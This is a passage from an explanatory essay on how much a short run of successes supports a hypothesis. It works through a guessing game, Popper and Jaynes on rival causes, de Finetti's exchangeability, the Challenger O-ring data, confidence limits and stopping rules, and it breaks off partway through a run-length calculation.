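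This approach also answers the question of which success rates should get a point mass. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) observe that we would like to be able to confirm any reasonable hypothesis about a rate, not only p = 1. Solomonoff's prior gives a positive probability to every rate that a computer can calculate, such as 1, 1/2 or 0.9. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) argues that the prior therefore avoids the problem of laws whose probability starts at zero and stays there.

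A made-up prior for five rounds illustrates the effect. It divides half of the belief in determinism equally among four simple patterns (always right, always wrong, and strict alternation beginning with either result) and spreads the other half evenly over all 32 sequences. Five successes then have a probability of 1/8 + 1/64, or 9/64, under determinism and 1/32 under fair chance, so the Bayes factor for determinism is 4.5. An irregular sequence has a probability of only 1/64 under determinism, which favors chance by two to one. After five successes, eight ninths of the belief in determinism is in "always right", which also predicts a sixth success. The remaining ninth is in a list of five results that makes no prediction about the sixth round.

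What counts as a short program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language with a one-digit command for "right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong". This objection is serious when there are so few data. Solomonoff's defenders reply that the priors from two languages differ at most by a constant factor, which depends on the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A long enough record outweighs any constant factor, but five results are too few. They multiply the odds of a deterministic hypothesis against a fair chance by at most 32 (2⁵), and no useful translator is as short as five digits.

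The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about ordinary language in the 1950s. He defined "grue" to apply to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. "Green" seems simpler to us, but a speaker who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

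Popper disagreed with Wrinch and Jeffreys that simpler theories are more probable. He thought they were less probable, because a simple theory usually makes precise claims, which can be false in more ways. Martin and colleagues report his conclusion that scientists want theories that say a great deal and so should not look for probable ones. He was right that a special case can never be more probable than the general claim that includes it. For example, "always succeeds" cannot be more probable than "succeeds at some fixed rate", which includes p = 1. But the argument doesn't apply to hypotheses that exclude each other. "Five successes" and "right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong" are equally precise, since each allows only one sequence, so an onlooker can consistently think the first more probable.

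In practice, the prior should depend on the simplicity of the pattern and also on what could have produced it. "The drunk is always right" and "the music expert is always right" are about equally short, but the second deserves a higher prior. We know much more about how many experts can recognize composers than about which programming language to use for measuring simplicity. Where we have such knowledge about possible causes, it is a better guide to the prior than simplicity is.

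### Popper's argument about rival causes

Even a prior that favors "always" doesn't settle why the guesser always succeeds. She may be watching the reflection in the kettle, or an accomplice may be signaling to her. Both explanations make five successes certain, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. If the reflection was three times as probable as the accomplice before the game, it is still three times as probable after any number of successes.

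Popper called this result "shattering", because it means that favorable evidence can never change the order of two hypotheses that both entail it. Martin and colleagues adapt his example of the swans. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that swans are white in Raleigh, North Carolina, and black everywhere else. An observer who never leaves Raleigh can count white swans for a lifetime without changing the odds between the two hypotheses. Popper also gave the example of Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation, which he held fitted the evidence available in 1917 equally well. That example is only approximate, because Einstein's theory already explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit better. Popper added that for any hypothesis and any evidence, someone can construct a rival like the Raleigh one.

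Bayesians can accept the calculation without agreeing that it is shattering. It would be odd if we could learn about swans elsewhere from white swans in Raleigh without relying on any other belief. The observations still make both hypotheses more probable, at the expense of any that predicted black swans in Raleigh. The constructed rival also has the same weakness as a trick deck. Before seeing any swans, a person who suspected that one city was an exception would have had no reason to pick Raleigh, so the Raleigh version deserves only a small share of the probability given to exceptional cities.

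Following Jaynes, Costa replies more broadly that inductive reasoning requires only that people change their beliefs consistently as they receive information, not that they pick the true hypothesis out of the data. Refutation is the extreme case, in which a hypothesis's probability falls to zero. Costa also objects that Popper offers no way to measure how well theories are doing before one of them fails. This answers the charge that Bayesian reasoning is useless, but someone could still be consistent after starting with the belief that the accomplice is a million times as probable as the kettle.

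In 1983 Popper and David Miller went further and argued that evidence never gives inductive support. They split a hypothesis h into "h or the evidence", which follows logically from the evidence, and "h or not the evidence", which they took to be the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. They proved that the evidence always lowers the probability of this second part.

The guessing game shows how this can happen. The second part is "either she always succeeds, or she misses at least once in the first five rounds". If "always" and blind guessing have equal priors, five successes raise the probability of "always" from 0.5 to 0.970 but lower the probability of the second part from 0.984 to 0.970. The second part becomes less probable because the successes rule out an early miss, which was one of the two ways it could be true.

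I. J. Good, Richard Jeffrey and others rejected Popper and Miller's conclusion. One reason to doubt it is that their second part is an odd definition of "what goes beyond the evidence". A prediction about the sixth round also goes beyond the evidence, and the five successes raise its probability from 0.75 to 0.985.

### Telepathy or trickery

Jaynes used the fixed ratio between rival causes to explain why reports of telepathy fail to convince skeptics. His example, in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, is a card-guessing experiment that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954. Blind guesses would be right one time in five, so Gloria Stewart should have had about 7,420 correct answers in 37,100 trials by chance. She had 9,410, almost 26 standard deviations more. If chance and telepathy were the only possibilities, the probability of telepathy would start with over a hundred nines after the decimal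 point.

Jaynes remained unconvinced because readers of the report can think of other explanations. Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror that the researchers failed to notice, much as the guesser might use the kettle. Someone might have recorded the answers carelessly, left out her bad days or invented the data. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", even the honest mistakes. Each could produce the reported score as easily as telepathy could, and he considered each more probable than telepathy to begin with.

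The same reasoning applies to Savage's drunken friend. Jaynes put his prior for extrasensory perception at about one in ten billion. The table uses that figure as the prior for foresight, and one in a thousand as the prior for a trick that never fails.

| Correct calls in a row | Luck | Trickery | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 1 in 320 million |
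| 10 | 0.494 | 0.506 | 1 in 20 million |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 in 10 million |

Each correct call doubles the odds of both trickery and foresight against luck. A longer run therefore makes the audience surer that the friend is cheating. But trickery was ten million times as probable as foresight at the start and remains so, so the probability of foresight can never rise above about one in ten million.

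The blog post *The Nines Deck and Scientific Reasoning* finds the same omission in some arguments for the Resurrection. It compares them to drawing a string of nines from a deck that may be one of several kinds. Apologists rule out a few simple alternatives and then accept the explanation they prefer, even though it had an extremely low prior probability and other explanations remain.

This way of reasoning can also lead people to reject something true. Jaynes writes that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed meteorites as folklore, since stones falling from the sky were rare and seemed absurd. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle, France, in 1803 left fragments that the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists could study. Skeptics could have dismissed more stories of falling stones by doubting the storytellers, but deception explained the fragments much less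 well.

### When the suspected cause was always present

A run can also fail to show whether the suspected cause matters at all. In a puzzle from an online forum, Grandma calls on Thursday to say she is coming over, and she comes on Friday, two weeks in a row. In the third week she does not call. What is the probability that she comes on Friday?

The answers included the following:

- **3/4.** The calls have nothing to do with the visits, so Laplace's rule applies to two visits in two weeks.
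- **1/2.** Each week has four possible combinations of call and visit, and Laplace's method adds one imaginary week of each. The only weeks without a call are then imaginary ones, half with a visit and half without.
- **1/3.** Visits without a call are probably rare, so the prior for their rate leans towards zero and has an average of 1/3.
- **4/23.** Each day is a separate trial, with or without a call and with or without a visit, and most days have had no visit.
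- **1/500.** The prediction depends on what followed similar strings of days in the past, and no visit has ever followed a day without a call.

All of these people had the same facts, which included no Friday that followed a Thursday without a call. The person who answered 1/3 noticed that the first two weeks had not affected the result, which was just the average of the prior. Another contributor preferred to phone Grandma and ask how she was and whether she was coming.

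The guessing game has the same gap if the kettle stood on the shelf throughout. Let p₁ be the guesser's success rate with the kettle there and p₀ her rate without it. The likelihood of the run is p₁⁵, which does not depend on p₀. If the onlooker starts with independent uniform priors for the two rates, five successes raise her estimate of p₁ from 1/2 to 6/7 and leave her estimate of p₀ at 1/2. Her estimate of p₀ still comes entirely from the prior, so the difference between the two estimates does not show an effect of the kettle.

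She can fill the gap with outside knowledge, for example that most people are right half the time in this game. But this guesser may not be typical. If she can read faces, p₀ might be 0.9, and the kettle would have contributed very little to her five successes.

### Removing, varying and predicting

Causes that explain the first five rounds equally well may lead to different success rates under other conditions. The table shows the success rate each explanation implies if someone covers the kettle with a cloth or puts a screen in front of the hider's face. It assumes the guesser reads faces correctly 90% of the time.

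| Explanation | As in the first five rounds | Kettle covered | Face screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reflection in the kettle | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reading the hider's face | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both skills, using the kettle when possible | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the guesser gets only two out of five right with the kettle covered, the result favors the reflection over face-reading by a factor of about 39. It does not favor the reflection over luck, because the expected success rate with the kettle covered is one half under both explanations. The evidence against luck comes from rounds with the kettle in view, so the next step is to uncover it. Five more successes would then raise the Bayes factor for the reflection over luck from 32 to 1,024.

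Other things may change along with the cloth, such as the hider growing tired or more careful as the evening goes on. If the kettle is uncovered in the early rounds and covered in the later ones, the effect of these changes can't be separated from the effect of the kettle. Tossing a coin before each round to decide whether to use the cloth mostly solves this, because these changes then affect covered and uncovered rounds about equally on average.

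Removing a cause can also mislead when another cause can take its place. A guesser with both skills would still be right 90% of the time with the kettle covered, so an onlooker might conclude that she had never used the kettle. Covering the kettle and screening the face together would reduce her success rate to 50%.

Making the kettle's reflection misleading is a stronger test than covering the kettle. The hider could place the coin under the left cup where the reflection shows it, then slip it under the right cup behind her hand. A guesser who relies on the kettle should then be wrong every time. Five straight misses would have a probability of 1/32 by luck and 1/100,000 for someone who reads faces correctly 90% of the time. They would be likely only under the two explanations in which the guesser relies on the kettle.

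The onlooker can also test each explanation on new people and places. If the reflection explains the run, a stranger who sits in the same chair and knows where to look should succeed from the first round, and the original guesser should do no better than chance in a room without shiny surfaces unless she has another method. If she has an unusual talent, she should still succeed in the new room, and the stranger should do no better than chance in her chair. Such tests can distinguish between two of Popper's rival hypotheses, which agreed only about the cases already seen.

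Wright builds similar precautions into his three challenges. The coin comes from the questioner's own pocket, which makes a trick coin less credible. The barman numbers the glasses out of sight, so the person who serves the wine cannot give the answers away, and the group avoids famous pieces of music that anyone might recognize. These precautions lower the prior probability of the other explanations, so a perfect score is more likely to be due to skill. They don't change the Bayes factor of a perfect score over luck.

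Jaynes learned the value of new cases from his own work. He and Larry Bretthorst had found a way to estimate frequencies in magnetic resonance data that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. Other researchers did not believe them at first, and Jaynes thought a claimed improvement of 50% would have been better received. He and Bretthorst then gave away their computer programs so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves, and the method came to be accepted.

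## Whether the five trials share one success rate

The likelihood p⁵ assumes that the guesser had the same success rate in every round and that no result affected another. If her rate varied, the likelihood is the product of the five rates. If she was certain to succeed in four rounds and had a rate of 0.59 in the other, a perfect score was about as probable as with a rate of 0.9 in all five. Someone who sees only the five successes cannot tell these cases apart. If the rounds influenced one another or depended on a common factor, multiplying the separate rates gives the wrong answer.

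### Exchangeable trials

An onlooker can start from Johnson's weaker assumption that the rounds are exchangeable, which means that the order of successes and misses doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Exchangeable rounds need not be independent. Under a uniform prior on the success rate, the chance of success in the second round is 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a miss, but a success followed by a miss and a miss followed by a success each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

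The theorem that de Finetti published in *La prévision* (1937) explains this kind of dependence. It applies to an endless series of trials with two possible outcomes. If the series is exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as for independent trials that share one unknown success rate. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, gives the formula for the probability of a particular sequence with h successes in n trials:

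∫₀¹ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(p)

Here μ is a prior on p, and the onlooker's probabilities for the sequences determine it uniquely. For five successes the formula gives the average of p⁵ over μ, which is 1/6 if μ is uniform. So anyone who judges the rounds exchangeable will reason as if the guesser had a fixed success rate, even if she doubts that such a rate exists.

The theorem can fail if the series has to end. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) gives the example of two trials in which exactly one succeeds, and each is equally likely to be the success. Dealing both cards from a shuffled pair, one red and one black, fits this description if red counts as success. The two trials are exchangeable, but they never have the same result. Two independent trials with the same success rate p have the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one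 half for every p, so no prior on p can reproduce the card deal. If the five trials are part of a long exchangeable series, the formula is approximately right.

According to Huttegger, Rudolf Carnap's early work held that rationality requires a person with no evidence about the order of the results to judge them exchangeable. De Finetti regarded exchangeability as a personal judgment that depends on knowing something about the situation. An onlooker who uses Laplace's rule while denying that the trials are exchangeable is inconsistent, but she need not judge them exchangeable. If she suspects that someone might put the kettle away partway through, she should think three successes followed by two misses more probable than the same results in a scattered order.

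### What the count leaves out

When trials are exchangeable, the number of successes contains all the evidence about the success rate p. The order matters if each result can affect the next. In the simplest model of this kind, a Markov chain, the chance of success depends only on the previous result. The table compares this model with a single fixed rate for two records: five successes, and the sequence success, failure, success, failure, success. The fixed rate has a uniform prior. In the Markov model, the first trial has a success rate of one half, and the rates after a success and after a failure have separate uniform priors.

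| | Five successes | Strict alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the record, fixed rate | 1/6 | 1/60 |
| Probability of the record, Markov chain | 1/10 | 1/18 |
| Chance that the sixth succeeds, fixed rate | 0.857 | 0.571 |
| Chance that the sixth succeeds, Markov chain | 0.833 | 0.250 |

The five rounds went success, miss, success, miss, success. A miss followed each of the first two successes, but an onlooker who looks only at the total of three successes in five expects another success next. The alternation favors the Markov model by a factor of 3.3.

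Five successes favor the fixed rate over the Markov model by a factor of only 1.7. The two models make similar predictions for the sixth round but different ones after a miss. If the guesser got the sixth round wrong, her chance in the seventh would be 75% under the fixed rate and 50% under the Markov model. An unbroken run contains no misses, so it provides no evidence about whether one miss would lead to more, as believers in a "hot hand" in sports might expect it to.

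*De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) proves a version of the theorem for such cases. It assumes that two sequences are equally probable if both start with the same result and contain the same number of each kind of transition, such as from success to miss. For processes that keep returning to their starting point, this assumption holds exactly when the process is a mixture of Markov chains. But transition counts can also fail to reveal a pattern. Two successes followed by two misses, repeated indefinitely, would look like chance because a success follows a success half the time.

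### Setting patterns aside

In a 2025 blog post, *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that a reasonable prior should not be exchangeable. He imagines 20 coin flips that alternate strictly between heads and tails, starting with heads. He thinks the next flip is more likely to be heads, which would continue the pattern. After an irregular sequence with ten heads and ten tails, he favors neither outcome. Under an exchangeable prior, the chance of heads next must be the same in both cases, because the two sequences are equally probable and remain so when a head is added to each.

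Schwarz's solution is to divide the prior into two parts. One covers a finite list of deterministic patterns, such as strict alternation. The other covers all remaining sequences, and he suggests that de Finetti's theorem applies to it.

The solution works, but one step in the argument needs correcting. Schwarz says that the second part is not exchangeable, because it excludes patterned sequences but keeps their irregular rearrangements. He also says that it is a mixture of independent trials, because the excluded sequences had probability zero anyway. These claims conflict, since every mixture of independent trials is exchangeable, and the claim about the mixture is correct. If the success rate is strictly between 0 and 1, each particular endless sequence has probability zero, so excluding it changes no probabilities. Twenty alternating flips can still occur by chance, because only endless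 alternation is excluded. The list of excluded patterns can even be infinite, because the standard rules of probability also give a total of zero to any infinite list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

"Always succeeds" is a deterministic pattern, but independent trials also produce it when p = 1. If the prior on p has a point mass at 1, an endless run of successes has positive probability. Excluding that run removes the point mass and leaves a mixture of independent trials with rates below 1. So an onlooker can put "always succeeds" on the list of patterns or give it a point mass in the prior on p. If she does both, her total probability for it is the sum of the two.

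Suppose that strict alternation starting with a success has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and that a fixed success rate with a uniform prior has the rest. Five alternating results raise the probability of strict alternation to 5.7%, and 20 raise it to 99.97%. If the 1 in 1,000 goes instead to a rule that every trial succeeds, five straight successes raise the probability of that rule to only 0.6%. The successes are weaker evidence for their rule because, under a fixed but unknown rate, they are ten times as probable as the five alternating results.

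Schwarz would also give independent trials their own share of the prior, separate from that of Markov chains in general. Independent trials are the special case of a Markov chain in which the success rate is the same after a success as after a miss. A smooth prior over the two rates gives that exact equality zero probability.

### Trials with a shared cause

Results can also agree because they share a cause. Suppose the hider always uses the left cup, and the guesser, who does not know this, picks a cup at random and stays with it. Her first guess then decides all five results, so she gets a perfect score by luck half the time, compared with one time in 32 if she guesses afresh each round.

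The correlation between two trials, ρ, measures this kind of dependence. It is 0 for independent trials and 1 for trials that always have the same result. If every pair among n trials has correlation ρ and each trial has variance σ², the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent trials has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of trials:

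m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five trials therefore count as about 1.7 independent ones when ρ is 0.5, and as one when ρ is 1. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ however many trials there are, so a correlation of 0.5 limits it to two. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same problem for information sources in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and found that a set of sources with related errors is worth no more than a smaller number of independent ones.

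The effective number describes the precision of an average, but to get a Bayes factor we need a model of how luck could be correlated. In the next table, the first round decides all five with probability ρ. Otherwise, the guesser makes five separate blind guesses. The last column compares "always" with this kind of luck.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of trials | Probability of five lucky successes | Bayes factor for "always" |
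|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.031 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.078 | 12.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.266 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the Bayes factor by more than half. At 0.5, a run of 20 successes would give a factor of only 4.0. An onlooker cannot tell from the run which row applies, because five identical results could come from a strong correlation or from a high success rate. To find out, the onlooker would have to compare groups of rounds, for example groups with different hiders.

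Correlation between rounds can also be useful. Rounds that share an unknown success rate are correlated for that reason alone (under a uniform prior, ρ is 1/3), and this correlation lets an onlooker learn about the sixth round from the first five. The five rounds are five trials of how well the guesser does with the kettle on the shelf, which is what matters if it will stay there. They are closer to a single trial of how well she does in other people's kitchens.

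### The space shuttle before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The National Research Council counts 24 successful shuttle flights before it. The rule of succession gives a 1 in 26 chance of failure on the 25th flight.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found much lower estimates at NASA. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The flight record could not have justified the managers' figure, because a run of 24 successes has a probability of 0.79 if the failure rate is 1 in 100 and almost 1 if it is 1 in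 100,000. That is a Bayes factor of only 1.3 in favor of the managers' figure.

Solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's two boosters, had a longer record. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Because each shuttle used two boosters, the risk per shuttle flight was about double the rate for a single rocket. NASA officials objected that these rockets carried no crew. In effect, they denied that shuttle flights were exchangeable with other rocket flights. That judgment is reasonable, but it does not make the older record irrelevant. Huttegger explains that de Finetti proposed a form of partial exchangeability for trials of different types, in which results of one type can still affect predictions about another.

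NASA later recalculated the early risk using what it had learned from the whole program. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. If the risk stayed at 1 in 12, the chance of 24 straight successes was about 12%. The rule of succession, which uses no knowledge of rockets, gave less than half the recalculated risk but came much closer to it than the engineers or the managers did.

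The Challenger accident began in a joint of the right booster. Rubber O-rings sealed the booster's joints. The joints opened slightly under pressure at ignition, so the rings had to spring back quickly to fill the gap, and cold rubber springs back slowly. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes tests that Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, ran in 1985. At 100°F an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

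On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of the earlier flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included. O-rings suffered damage on three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F or above, and on all four with temperatures of 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about one time in 300. (This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line comes from the same data.)

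If all 24 flights are treated as one exchangeable series, the rule of succession gives a 31% chance of O-ring damage on the next flight. If the four cold flights are treated as a separate series, it gives 83%. Even those four flights launched in much warmer weather than Challenger. The air temperature at Challenger's launch was 36°F, which the Rogers Commission found was 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The joint that failed was at about 28°F. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) describes the forecast NASA needed as an "enormous extrapolation", from flights at 53–81°F to one at 31°F.

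Thiokol had told NASA in February 1985 that low temperatures made it more likely that hot gas would get past the O-rings. But a count of successful flights leaves out both temperature and near misses. All seven flights with damaged O-rings were among the 24 successes. Officials were reassured by one of them because the damage was only a third as deep as an O-ring could withstand, which they called a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. He compared relying on past flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

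### Varied and identical conditions

A run under varied conditions can reveal this kind of dependence. Suppose the guesser plays five rounds in five different rooms, only one of which has a kettle. If she depends on the kettle and otherwise guesses at random, the probability of a perfect score is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. If she has a skill that works anywhere, it is 1. Five successes then favor the general skill over the kettle by a factor of 16. Five successes beside the same kettle would not favor either explanation. Both runs favor the general skill over luck by a factor of 32.

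Varying the conditions helps only if the change can separate the two explanations, and changing the color of the cups would not. Earlier shuttle flights took place at temperatures that differed by almost 30 degrees, but never in the cold that Challenger faced. Failure must also be possible under the new conditions. If the cups in four of the rooms are made of glass, anyone would succeed there, so those four successes are no evidence of skill. Someone who only wants to know how the guesser will do in the same room with the same kettle learns most from repeating the rounds there.

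The idea that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly is known in philosophy as the variety-of-evidence thesis. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions to it in a model where an unreliable source gives its answers at random. Suppose one in ten test kits for gold is accurate. The others are faulty and give a positive result at random one time in five, whatever the metal. Five positives from five different kits favor gold by a factor of about 9, but five from the same kit favor it by a factor of about 350. A faulty kit would very rarely give five positives in a row, so the repeated results are evidence that this kit is accurate.

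Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources are often biased in a consistent direction. Suppose one in five faulty kits always gives a positive result and the rest always give a negative one. Five positives from different kits still favor gold by a factor of about 9, but five from the same kit favor it by a factor of only 1.6, because the last four add nothing to the first. But Claveau also found that when sources are partly independent, making them more independent does not always strengthen the evidence.

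In the guessing game, luck corresponds to the kits that give random results, and the kettle to a kit that always reads positive.

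## Tests, confidence limits and stopping rules

Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it would mislead people who used it many times, whatever the true success rate. This lets them avoid choosing a prior. Their main tools for a result like five out of five are the significance test and the confidence limit.

### Testing the run against luck

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the guesser guesses blindly, with a success rate of one half. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. (It is unrelated to the success rate p, despite the name.) Many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

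The p-value of five correct guesses depends on which results count as extreme. In a one-sided test, only high scores count, and the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. In a two-sided test, five straight misses are just as extreme, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Only the one-sided result is significant at the 5% level.

A one-sided test suits an onlooker who would have put five straight misses down to chance, while a two-sided test suits one who would have suspected from them that the hider was misleading the guesser. Either is defensible if she chooses it before the game. If she picks the side after seeing the results, blind guessers will give her a false alarm in 6.25% of sets, more than the 5% she is aiming for. Five rounds are also too few for a two-sided test at the 5% level, because even a perfect score gives a p-value of 0.0625. A sixth straight success would lower it to 0.031.

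The one-sided p-value and the likelihood of blind guessing are both 0.031 here, but neither is the probability that the guesser was lucky.

### Lower limits for the success rate

A confidence limit extends the test from one half to every other rate. The exact lower limit is the point below which a one-sided test rejects every rate:

1. At a success rate of p, five successes have probability p⁵. No score is higher, so this is also the one-sided p-value.
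2. A test at the 5% level rejects each rate for which p⁵ is below 0.05.
3. The boundary is the fifth root of 0.05, which is 0.549.

The one-sided 95% confidence interval runs from 0.549 to 1. A two-sided interval allows an error of 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the fifth root of 0.025, or 0.478, to 1. A success rate of one half lies outside the one-sided interval but inside the two-sided one, which matches the two p-values.

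The table compares these limits with two common approximations and with the equivalent Bayesian bound.

| Method | Lower limit after 5 successes | After 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 0.549 | 0.970 |
| Exact, two-sided 95% | 0.478 | 0.964 |
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 0.566 | 0.963 |
| Rule of three, one-sided 95% | 0.400 | 0.970 |
| Uniform prior, 95% probability | 0.607 | 0.971 |

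Edwin Wilson's 1927 method uses a normal approximation but avoids the zero-width interval that Megill and Pavičić criticized. It calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed rate of 1, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. For n straight successes the lower limit is n/(n + 1.96²), or 0.566 when n is 5. The interval therefore excludes one half, which the exact two-sided interval includes. But with five trials Wilson's interval can miss the true rate more often than the intended 5%. A guesser with a true rate of 0.56 gets all five right in 5.5% of sets and all five wrong in 1.6%. The interval excludes her rate in both cases, so its error rate is 7.2%.

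When n trials produce no failures, the rule of three approximates the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate as 3/n. The exact limit q satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − q) = −3.00, and ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q when q is small. After 100 successes the rule gives 0.030, and the exact limit is 0.0295. After five it gives 0.6 instead of 0.451, because the approximation is poor when q is near one half. The error is on the cautious side, since a success rate of 0.4 would produce five straight successes only 1% of the time, which makes 0.6 in effect a 99% limit. After two successes the rule gives a limit of 1.5, which is impossible for a failure rate.

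The 95% describes the method: whatever a guesser's true rate, the exact one-sided limit will lie above it in at most 5% of her sets of five rounds. This does not mean that this guesser's rate has a 95% probability of being above 0.549. That probability depends on the prior, and is 97% with a uniform prior but 46% for the onlooker who initially gave blind guessing a probability of 0.90. A prior that adds one imaginary failure and no successes gives exactly 95%.

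The Bayesian bound of 0.607 has a different guarantee. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, bounds calculated this way would be too high in exactly 5% of sets. For some rates the bound is too high more often. A guesser with a true rate of 0.6, for example, gets a perfect score 7.8% of the time, and the bound is then too high. Other rates make up for this if the uniform prior is right, but someone who does not trust that prior has good reason to prefer the exact limit.

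Neither approach gives evidence against p = 1, since the upper limit is 1 after every unbroken run. The limits also depend on the assumptions behind p⁵ that the rounds were independent and had the same success rate.

### The same record under different plans

A p-value includes the probability of results that did not occur, so it depends on what could have occurred. Suppose the guesser is right five times and then misses. If the plan was to play six rounds, the p-value is the probability of a result at least as good, meaning five or six correct, which is 7/64, or 0.109. If the plan was to play until the first miss, it is the probability of five or more successes before that miss, which is 1/32, or 0.031. The record is significant under the second plan but not under the first.

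The probability of this exact record is p⁵(1 − p) under either plan, so a Bayesian reaches the same posterior from both. This is an instance of the likelihood principle, which holds that when two experiments on the same unknown quantity yield results with proportional likelihoods, the results should support the same conclusions about it. P-values, significance levels and confidence levels all violate this principle, as Mayo (2014) explains in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*. Jeffreys counted this against p-values, complaining that they can lead people to reject a true hypothesis because it failed to predict results that never happened.

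Frequentists reply that researchers can mislead themselves if they ignore the stopping rule, the rule for when to end the trials. Mayo's blog post *U-Phil: Blogging the Likelihood Principle* (2012) compares two researchers who test whether a quantity's average is zero. One plans to take 169 measurements. The other keeps measuring until the sample average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for significance, which happens at the 169th measurement. Their results are equivalent under the likelihood principle, but the second researcher was certain to reach the threshold eventually even if the true average was zero.

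How much optional stopping troubles a Bayesian depends on the prior. A researcher who gives the null hypothesis a positive probability cannot easily manufacture strong evidence against it by choosing when to stop. If the guesser is blind, the chance that the Bayes factor for any given rival over the null ever reaches k is at most 1/k. For example, someone who plays on until the evidence favors "always" over luck by 32 to 1 has a 1 in 32 chance of getting there, because a single miss rules out "always". A smooth prior, which gives the chance rate no probability of its own, doesn't provide this protection. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that a fair coin favors heads will pass 97.5% at some point if the tossing never stops. The frequentist objection is therefore a good one against Bayesians who use smooth priors.

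In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that frequentists are committed to the likelihood principle by two principles they already hold. Applied to the guessing game, his argument is roughly this:

1. Someone tosses a coin to decide whether the guesser will play six rounds or play until her first miss. She is then right five times and misses.
2. By the conditionality principle, once we know which plan the coin chose, the plan that it did not choose is irrelevant.
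3. By the sufficiency principle, a summary that keeps all the information about p is as good as the full data. The record has the same probability under both plans at every p, so a summary can leave out the plan.
4. The record must therefore mean the same under either plan.

The second step uses the conditionality principle, which David Cox had proposed in 1958 and which Mayo's post *A Perfect Time to Binge Read the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2020) calls as obvious as anything could be. But Mayo denies that Birnbaum's conclusion follows, arguing that a statistician can hold both of the proof's principles and still violate the likelihood principle. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replied that her refutation fails because she interprets the conditionality principle differently from Birnbaum. Evans (2014), in a comment under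 the same title, argued that the proof does not establish what people commonly believe it does. Bayesians do not need the proof, because their posteriors depend on the data only through the likelihood.

Even a Bayesian cannot ignore the stopping rule if the decision to stop depended on anything other than the recorded results. For example, if the game ended after five rounds because the hider noticed the kettle and took it away, that ending is evidence about what caused the run.

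### Runs that someone picked out

Leaving out the surrounding results is a different matter from choosing when to stop. A run of five heads somewhere in 100 tosses of a fair coin is the normal outcome. To calculate its probability, let f(n) be the number of sequences of n tosses that do not contain five heads in a row. When n is at least five, each of these sequences starts with zero to four heads and then a tail, so

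f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2) + f(n − 3) + f(n − 4) + f(n − 5)

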